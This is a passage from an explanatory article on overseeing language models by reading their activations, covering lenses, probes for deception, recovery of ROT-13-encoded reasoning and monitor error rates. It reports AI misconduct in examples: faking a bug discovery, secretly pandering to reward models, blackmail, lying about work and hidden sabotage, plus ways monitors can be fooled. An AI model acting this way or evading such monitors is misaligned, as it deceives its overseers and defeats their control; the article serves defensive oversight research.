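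Researchers can partly get around this by building models with known secrets, or by changing an activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Both methods give evidence about a tool, but it is unclear how far that evidence applies to secrets that nobody planted.

### Errors in the reader

Monitors that read chains of thought are often trained models, but a person can check their conclusions by reading the transcript. Most tools that describe activations are also trained models, and a person can't check their descriptions the same way, because a file of activations contains only numbers.

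In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They point out that this training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even interpretable. The descriptions still became more informative over training, but they can include false claims (confabulations).

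A tool that describes activations in fluent text can also be right by guessing from context. Barez and colleagues cite two results that suggest this is common. In one, agents with activation-reading tools predicted how a model would behave in altered situations no better than agents that had only the transcript. In the other, researchers solved standard benchmarks for these tools without access to the target model's internals, so a high score on those benchmarks doesn't show that a tool reads activations.

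However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using their tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tools apparently help on some tasks, and a buyer should ask for a comparison against a reader that sees only the text.

### Presence and use

A correct reading can still mislead, because the model may never act on most of what a vector holds.

A tool can find things in a network's activations that the network never learned. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result that, in a single-layer network with suitable random weights, an outsider can read from the activations whether both features in any pair of input features are present, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width. So a classifier might detect "mentions a bank and mentions a password" in a network that has learned nothing about either.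 The classifier would be measuring what an outsider can compute from the activations, which may have little to do with what the network computes.

The same survey separates six claims that people might make about a feature. Applied to "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, they look like this:

| Claim | What it would mean for "Texas" |
| --- | --- |
| Representation | Some method guesses better with the activation than without it |
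| Accessibility | A stated type of method recovers "Texas" to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | Researchers have found the network's own direction for "Texas" |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causal deployment | Changing "Texas" changes the answer by the expected route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to |

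A successful classifier supports the first two claims, but accusing a model of scheming requires at least the fifth. A model editing a spy novel should represent deception, so an alarm triggered by the concept alone would repeatedly give false alarms during the edit.

A model can write down a consideration and then ignore it, just as its activations can represent information it doesn't use. But an overseer can test whether a written sentence mattered by deleting it and running the model again. To do the same with activations, the overseer first has to find the direction that represents the consideration.

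### When the tool finds nothing

A tool that detects no deception in a model's activations may be using the wrong method. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two rare features are stored in a single number, where one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. A method that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly, and fails only when they occur together and cancel. The best linear method never explains more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. A poor score from a linear classifier therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

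How much reassurance silence should give depends on how often the tool catches real cases. Say an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the tool raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. If it catches 60% of the harmful ones, then after a clean result the chance is

> (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

If the monitor catches 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The auditor needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, but without an answer key, they can measure the catch rate only on constructed cases. The same formula applies to a clean transcript, where the true catch rate is also hard to know, but a person can at least reread the transcript for something the monitor missed.

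### A new model needs new tools

A monitor that reads English can be used on any model that writes English, but tools for reading activations don't transfer as easily between models. The direction that represents "Texas" in one network has no particular meaning in another, which may not even use vectors of the same length.

Knowing that one model has a "deception" direction is a good reason to look for one in its successor, but someone still has to find it and test it again. Some researchers have proposed that all models converge on similar internal representations, which would make this easier. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for a weak version of this proposal, in which separately trained models develop similar features and circuits. The evidence that the representations themselves converge is thinner, and recent studies have found it fragile.

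### Could vectors be more honest than text?

The comparison so far assumes an ideal transcript, but real transcripts are getting worse. GPT-6 Astra is far better than its predecessor at shaping its reasoning on request, and any model that can choose its words can to some extent write for its audience. By contrast, a vector that a model passes from one step to the next only has to be useful to the later computation, so it is not composed for a reader.

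*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* argues that latent reasoning has some advantages for oversight. A model can mislead its overseers by writing an innocent chain of thought and doing something else, but a vector has no human-readable version to falsify. Vectors are also compressed, so there are fewer of them to check, and it is harder to spread one idea thinly over many tokens. More speculatively, the write-up suggests that a model that learns to fake its written reasoning might come to treat itself as a liar in general, and that keeping reasoning separate from text might avoid this.

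The argument is reasonable but limited, and the same write-up still leans towards the view that latent reasoning is worse for safety. Vectors are hard to fake because they have no intended reader, but that also makes them hard to understand. The argument also assumes that training doesn't reward a model for how its vectors look to an overseer. If developers penalised a model whenever an activation reader reported bad intentions, training could favour vectors that fool that reader, much as grading the chain of thought can teach a model to write harmless-looking prose. Ordinary models in use today have activations as well as text, so an overseer can get any benefit from hard-to-fake vectors without giving up the transcript.

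### Neither method gets an exemption

Some people go further and conclude that only a model's internals can provide real assurance, because a deceptive model can write anything. Amodei has expressed a related hope that, with a good enough view inside a model, developers might be able to systematically block all the tricks that get past its safeguards. At present, they can find these tricks only by experiment.

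Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to find this reasoning persuasive but now rejects it. The argument holds behaviour and text to a strict standard, because a sufficiently intelligent system could manipulate them, but doesn't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability methods make errors, lack a ground truth and are hard to use to prove that deception is absent. Nanda expects that, with current methods, neither approach will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, and recommends using several imperfect ones together. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Nanda praised probes, which are simple classifiers, as a boring technique that actually works.

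I think this is right about high reliability, but the value of a second method depends on whether the two methods fail on the same cases. If a text monitor misses 20% of bad behaviour and an activation monitor misses 30%, then 6% gets past both if their failures are independent, and up to 20% if their failures overlap. There is some reason to expect them to fail on different cases, since leaving a sentence out of the transcript doesn't remove the computation behind it. Researchers still have to measure the overlap, which could differ between models.

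The big interpretability teams have moved roughly in the direction Nanda recommends. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations more urgent.

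Several of the difficulties look practical. Handling the volume of activations and refitting the tools take money and computing time, and AI agents can do more and more of this work. Researchers need experiments to tell whether a model uses the information present in its activations, but they can run them one claim at a time. Superposition is probably a practical difficulty too. If a later layer can extract a feature from a vector, an outside tool with the right method can as well. Where features cancel completely, as in the last case of the three-feature example, the network can't recover them from that vector either.

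Researchers may never have an answer key for activations or a way to prove that something is absent from a network. Better experiments can make a particular reading more credible, but they won't produce an independent record of what an activation meant, and without one nobody can fully measure a reader's errors. Proving absence is even harder because the claim covers every form in which a network might represent the thing in question. In principle, an overseer could avoid the problem by running only the parts of a model that somebody has explained and deleting the rest, but that would require a nearly complete account of the network, which neither team now treats as its main goal.

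## Reading activations through the model's own vocabulary

Every language model has an unembedding matrix, which turns the vector at the end of each pass into token scores. An overseer can apply the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the network. Researchers call tools built on this idea lenses. A lens is a fixed map that turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. Lenses take the least compute of any method for reading an activation without deciding beforehand what to look for.

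### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. ("Logits" are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) Layers only add to the residual stream, so for the vector h_l at any layer l:

> h_final = h_l + (everything that the layers after l add)

The model computes its next-token probabilities from h_final, after a step called norm that rescales the vector to a standard size. The logit lens ignores the later layers and uses h_l instead:

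> model output = softmax(W_U · norm(h_final))
>
> logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a readable list. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" would ideally appear near the top in some middle layer and "Austin" in the last few.

The logit lens works well near the end of the network, where the remaining layers add little. It works badly in early layers, partly because much of the computation hasn't happened yet. The model may also store a concept along one direction in early layers and a different one at the output. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and at the output the first was the score for "Texas" and the second was the score for "cheese". If layer 10 stored Texas as (0, 1), the logit lens would give "cheese".

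The tuned lens corrects this mismatch with a learned matrix A and a learned constant b for each layer:

> tuned lens = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l · h_l + b_l))

Researchers train A and b to make the result match the model's actual output as closely as possible. Unfortunately, this rewards the lens for predicting the answer, when an overseer wants the steps before it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the two with their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. On one prompt, the model had to get to "Mars" on the way to the answer "red":

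| Lens | Top tokens in the early middle layers | Top tokens in later layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" | "red" |
| J-lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

A tuned lens would be a good choice for predicting what the model will output, but the researchers found it less useful than the plain logit lens for finding out how the model reached that output.

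### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also multiplies the activation by a matrix before applying the output layer, but researchers measure this matrix instead of training it. Take an activation at layer l, increase its j-th number by a tiny amount, and let the rest of the network run. Every number in the final vector will shift slightly. The shift in the i-th number, divided by the size of the nudge, is one entry of a matrix called the Jacobian:

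> J[i, j] = ∂h_final[i] / ∂h_l[j]

In the two-number example, slightly increasing the second number at layer 10 raises the first number at the output. If slightly increasing the first number also raises the second, J swaps the two numbers. It then turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the top token becomes "Texas".

A Jacobian from a single prompt isn't enough, because it mixes what a concept generally makes the model say with what this prompt happens to do with it. On the Dallas prompt, a little more "Texas" also means a little more "Austin". In a recipe it might mean more "brisket". Averaged over many contexts, these effects mostly wash out, and the tendency to say "Texas" remains. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, over every token position in them, and over the effect on the current token and all later ones:

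> J_l = average of ∂h_final(token t′) / ∂h_l(token t), for all t′ ≥ t
>
> J-lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens.

According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens. In the review's example, a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to come next.

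The reviewer also explains why measuring a map with the Jacobian works better than training one. A trained map picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including conclusions the model hasn't yet computed at the layer being read. The Jacobian avoids this because it measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to the activations, which is too small to trigger that further processing.

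*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, explains that fitting the lens takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) per vector entry for each text sequence. Gaperon would need 4,096 per sequence. But ten sequences work nearly as well as a thousand, and the reviewer fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs. Once fitted, the lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer. The *Jacobian Lens* collection has ready-made lenses to download for some open models.

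### The workspace experiments

Gurnee and colleagues argue more broadly that language models have something functionally similar to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss how close the parallel is in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but an overseer can use Gurnee and colleagues' results without settling that question.

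Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction whose score determines the token's place in the list. The researchers define the *J-space* as all activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25. It holds readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations.

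To test whether the model uses this small part, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap made the expected new answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

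Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". If the first swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

A different set of experiments compared the J-space with everything outside it. The researchers found each concept's direction without using the J-lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately:

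| Task | Share of the concept's variance in the J-space | Success swapping that part | Success swapping the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the item you are thinking of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unstated middle step | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Success means reaching the top five answers in the naming task and first place in the question task. When the researchers held the J-space fixed so that the concept couldn't re-enter it later, the 28% fell to 6%. This is strong evidence that a small, readable part of the activation largely determines the model's answers on these tasks.

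Other tasks barely use it. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when told to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. The researchers call such processing automatic. They can't predict in general which tasks will be automatic, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour could become so with enough practice.

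The most important result for oversight came from deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the deletion. On school maths problems, the deletion did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written text and the J-space therefore seem partly interchangeable as places to keep intermediate results. If so, when a model stops writing out its steps, at least some of them may remain readable with a lens.

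### Using the J-lens on Claude

Several of the paper's examples come from Anthropic's safety tests. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where it changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word about deception appeared in its text. In another test, Anthropic had trained a model to pander secretly to the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's responses, even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. It showed neither word in an ordinary version of the model, and the logit lens found neither in the trained one.

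The blackmail experiment is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt. When the researchers removed a set of directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that this was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour, though not the only one. The reviewer thinks the effect is probably real, but points out that removing the directions may only stop the model from writing words like "test", and that not having written them would itself change what the model does next.

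The evidence that these findings carry over to other models is mixed. The reviewer, who found the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling, repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the weaker model. On questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. *J-Lens* reports worse results on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers, and refitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely helped. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know how the workspace changes with size, so anyone using a small model should test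 the lens on known cases first.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens still produces mostly noise in the first third of the network. There may be nothing to read there, or the method may fail. *R-Lens*, a forum post, argues that the method fails, because computing a Jacobian for an early layer means going backwards through nearly the whole network, and errors can build up over that many layers.

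The R-lens changes only this backward calculation:

- It treats the scaling factor in each norm step as a constant.
- It treats the curved part of the feedforward block's activation function as a fixed multiplier.
- Where the block multiplies two branches together, it splits the credit evenly between them instead of counting it twice.

The model itself runs exactly as before, and the extra cost is negligible.

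On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens took until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked "Italy" below 1,000th. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens's direction for an intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's direction did.

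So early layers contain some content that a lens can translate into words, and part of the noise came from the tool. This doesn't show that they are part of a workspace, since linking sushi to Japan may be simple recall. It mostly helps an auditor follow a computation from layer to layer, because the J-lens finds most of the same concepts in later layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a different defect. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, although some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens, from October 2026, groups similar activations at each layer, fits a Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights:

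> J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_kJ_k

In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The lens also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out spurious tokens. It is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present this as an early result. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains many more variants.

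### Recovering reasoning written in ROT-13

Besides recovering steps that a model didn't write down, the lenses can help when it writes them in a form people can't read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Texas" becomes "Grknf". They then tried to recover the English from the model's activations without using any knowledge of the cipher.

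They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model. Prompting open models to reason in ROT-13 hadn't worked, so they fine-tuned this one to do it. They collected the model's responses to ordinary user requests, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 while leaving the final answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of the resulting examples.

The test consisted of 50 questions, each with two intermediate steps. One asked for the capital of the state in which America's first female astronaut was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its encoded reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, so it was working through the intermediate steps in the cipher, though with some errors.

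Fang and Marks applied the logit lens at every layer while the model wrote its encoded reasoning. In the middle-to-late layers, the top token was often the English form of the word the model was spelling in cipher. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

To recover whole transcripts, they built a pipeline:

1. Apply the logit lens at each token of the encoded reasoning and take the top token.
2. Drop repeated words.
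3. Have a small model, Llama-8B, rewrite the resulting string of words as readable English.
4. Have a larger model, Llama-70B, grade the result against the true reasoning, which the researchers obtained by reversing the cipher.

For comparison, Fang and Marks had the larger model grade the raw cipher text and pairs of transcripts from unrelated questions. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 added almost nothing, but keeping only tokens that the lens scored above a threshold improved the results significantly. Fang and Marks call the reconstructions' accuracy "substantial". The grades measure how closely a reconstruction resembles the truth overall, so they don't give an error rate for individual claims. The model that rewrites the words could also fill gaps with plausible guesses.

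ROT-13 is also about the easiest code for the lens to read, because every ROT-13 word has exactly one English counterpart. The training data was a translation of the model's own English reasoning, and fine-tuning made only limited changes to the network and left the unembedding matrix unchanged. The simplest thing for the model to learn was probably to keep reasoning in something close to English and convert it to cipher at the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge this, and expect that encoded reasoning would more likely arise in practice from reinforcement learning, which could produce a more complex code with no neat English equivalent and activations further from English.

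The experiment therefore shows that a model's activations can be readable even when its text is not. It gives little evidence about private languages that models develop on their own, and even less about the vectors that latent reasoning models pass between steps.

### What a list of words leaves out

A lens can show a concept by name only if the model's vocabulary has a single token for it. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, so some of its single tokens express what takes several words in English. The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the J-lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, such as an unexpected line of verse. Steering against these tokens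 made the model worse at recognising puns and poems, though the results are preliminary. An English-language model may well represent the same thing but have no single token through which the lens could show it.

Some concepts have no short name in any language. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a plan built around such a concept might not appear clearly in the J-lens even if the model represents it. They can't interpret the top tokens at some positions, and they don't know whether these tokens reflect noise, a concept without a name, or something they fail to recognise.

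The list also doesn't show how its words are related. If an auditor sees "user", "lie" and "manager", the model may be planning to lie to the user about the manager, or it may have detected that the manager lied to the user.

Long lists also make it easy to find whatever one is looking for. Listing ten tokens at each of 80 layers for every token of a 10,000-token response produces eight million entries, and "secret" or "fake" will probably be among them. The reviewer expects many false positives. To reduce this risk, an auditor should choose the words to count beforehand and run the same count on a normal model. Gurnee and colleagues did this in their test for hidden deception, and the normal model's count was near zero.

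### When to stop at a lens

A lens is a good place to start when the auditor has access to the model's weights, and sometimes it is enough. If the transcript omits something short that has a common name, such as a hint the model used or a suspicion that it is being tested, the lens may reveal the missing word. If the auditor can then confirm it some other way, for example by finding the fake bug in the code, more elaborate tools would add little. They would also add little when sorting thousands of transcripts to choose which ones a person should read, since a false alarm only wastes some reading time.

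The reviewer recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses and thinks it less useful for confirming them. An auditor whose accusation rests only on a word from the lens should look for more evidence. To learn how the concepts fit together, an auditor needs a tool that produces sentences, which costs more and carries a higher risk of confabulation. An alarm that runs continuously needs a measured error rate for one chosen property.

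An empty list is a poor reason to stop investigating, because the concept may have no single token, the behaviour may be automatic, or the content may be in a layer where the lens works poorly.

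## Testing for one known thing with a probe

A developer who needs an alarm with a measured error rate can train a probe, which is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property in a model's activations. Probes need very little extra compute because the monitored model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier model.

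### Building a probe

Whoever builds a probe first has to define the property precisely enough to label examples of it. Deception usually means intending to cause a false belief, and nobody can observe the intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. Its probes aren't meant to catch misleading statements that are true, but knowing falsehoods are much easier to label than deception. For example, if a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed, the transcript alone is enough to label the statement.

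Next, the builder collects examples with and without the property that are otherwise as alike as possible. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2025 for a deception probe that much later work builds on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Training leaves out the last five tokens, so it uses "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. Since the statement is identical both times, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

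Staged pairs like these are easy to make, but they may not resemble real misbehaviour. Examples from actual use are more realistic and much scarcer, though a few can help a lot. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes ones, such as requests for medical advice. Adding 32 examples from the target setting improved the probes significantly.

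The choice of contrast seems to matter most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and the wording of the two contrasting instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, although they compared only three layers.

Most probes read a single layer near the middle of the network, which keeps them small. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by testing candidate layers on held-out data. Cunningham and colleagues read all the layers together and found that more attacks got through when they used fewer layers.

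The classifier is usually a logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes

> p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here w is a direction, w · h is the activation's score along it, and b shifts the cutoff. Training picks w and b to minimise

> loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. If h has 4,096 numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, many directions separate the examples perfectly, and training may settle on one that works by accident. A more constrained option is to set w to the average activation of one group minus the average of the other. Small neural networks can pick up more complicated patterns, but they need more data.

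A probe gives a transcript one score per token, so the builder also has to combine them into one. Suppose ten harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.994, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5. But if the builder uses the maximum, one stray high score can get a harmless transcript flagged. A common compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. Attention probes instead learn how much weight to give each token. Averaging over all tokens works well when the property depends on the whole conversation, as it often did for McKenzie and colleagues.

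Finally, the builder runs the probe on ordinary traffic and sets a threshold that only a small share of harmless transcripts exceed, such as 1%. This step is easy to get wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated Apollo's probe and found that the released code computed the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. On one role-playing dataset, correcting this lowered the catch rate from 96% to 73.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

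When a monitor scores a session as it unfolds, the 1% false-alarm rate should apply to the whole session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds this way because one false flag can interrupt harmless work. Its test sessions average about 19 scored chunks, so if the false-alarm rate were 1% per chunk and errors were independent, about 17% of harmless sessions would trigger an alarm.

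A developer can also give each kind of error an explicit weight. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a legitimate security question, which looks much more like an attack, as less bad than a missed attack.

### How well probes work

Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Apollo's probe scored 0.96 to 0.999 on tests of strategic deception, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

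A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because it averages over all possible thresholds and a monitor can use only the strictest ones. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to detect agents that lied to users about their work. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 18.9% of the bad runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%. (The probe read a small open model that replayed the transcripts, so it had no access to the activations of the agents that lied.)

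Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative test of long inputs. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the four probes below only on short prompts. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
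| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean-pooled probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so testing it on short prompts alone would not have revealed the problem. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

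The window probe did worse in other unfamiliar settings. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the same text, missed 14% of the first kind and 21% of the second. Across all tests, the probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

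The best results on large recent models come from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes on nine open models, the largest being Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. They tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the model's answer as "No" and as "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

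On one set of these tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor given only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. On Qwen3.5-397B, with 1% false alarms, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. None of these monitors was given the written reasoning, so the comparison is fair for cases where that reasoning can't be read. But the agents were following instructions to sabotage, and the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so a deployed probe would probably do somewhat worse.

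Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got much worse results a few months earlier. Across 31 open models, their version of Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of harmless cases correctly cleared) of 0.85 on prompted lies. On models trained to have a secret and deny it, this fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The median AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

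Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same kinds of trained model, plus one of their own, and their most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. More varied training data evidently helps. However, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie did about as well, at 0.913, so it isn't clear that the probe adds anything to asking these models whether they lied.

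### When bad cases are rare

All of these tests contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does. Suppose a developer runs a probe on 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The probe catches 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

> true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95
>
> false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
>
> share of alarms that are real = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

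If half the transcripts in a test set were bad, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. At ten minutes per transcript, people would need nearly 1,700 hours to check the alarms from the million transcripts. If the probe caught 18.9% of bad transcripts, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, people would spend almost as long and find 19 bad transcripts.

A second, costlier check makes this manageable. Say a language model reads every transcript the probe flags, catches 90% of the bad ones, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

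| | Probe alone | Probe, then language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts the language model reads | 0 | 10,094 |
| Bad transcripts caught | 95 | about 86 |
| False alarms left for people | 9,999 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 30% |
| Hours of human checking | about 1,700 | about 48 |

The language model reads about 1% of the traffic, and the human work falls by 97%, but the system misses 14 bad transcripts instead of 5. The 2% estimate of the model's false-alarm rate may be too low, because the only harmless transcripts it reads are ones the probe has already flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of them, people would have to review about 2,000 false alarms, and only 4% of all alarms would be real.

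So the second check should make different mistakes from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a separate classifier model can do this. A probe and a classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two classifiers did. They tried a system of this kind on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, to detect help with weapons of mass destruction. The probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

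Kramár and colleagues instead used the language model only where the probe was unsure, about 8% of cases, and trusted the probe when its score was very high or very low. The combination had a lower error than either part alone, although the error bars were wide. For very rare misbehaviour, checking every high score is safer, since even the highest scores may mostly be false alarms.

### Surface cues

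A probe may separate its training examples by something that merely correlates with the property it is meant to detect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that even an AUROC of 0.998 does not necessarily mean that a probe has identified malicious content.

Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies told by language models, includes a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's standard probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually gives honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

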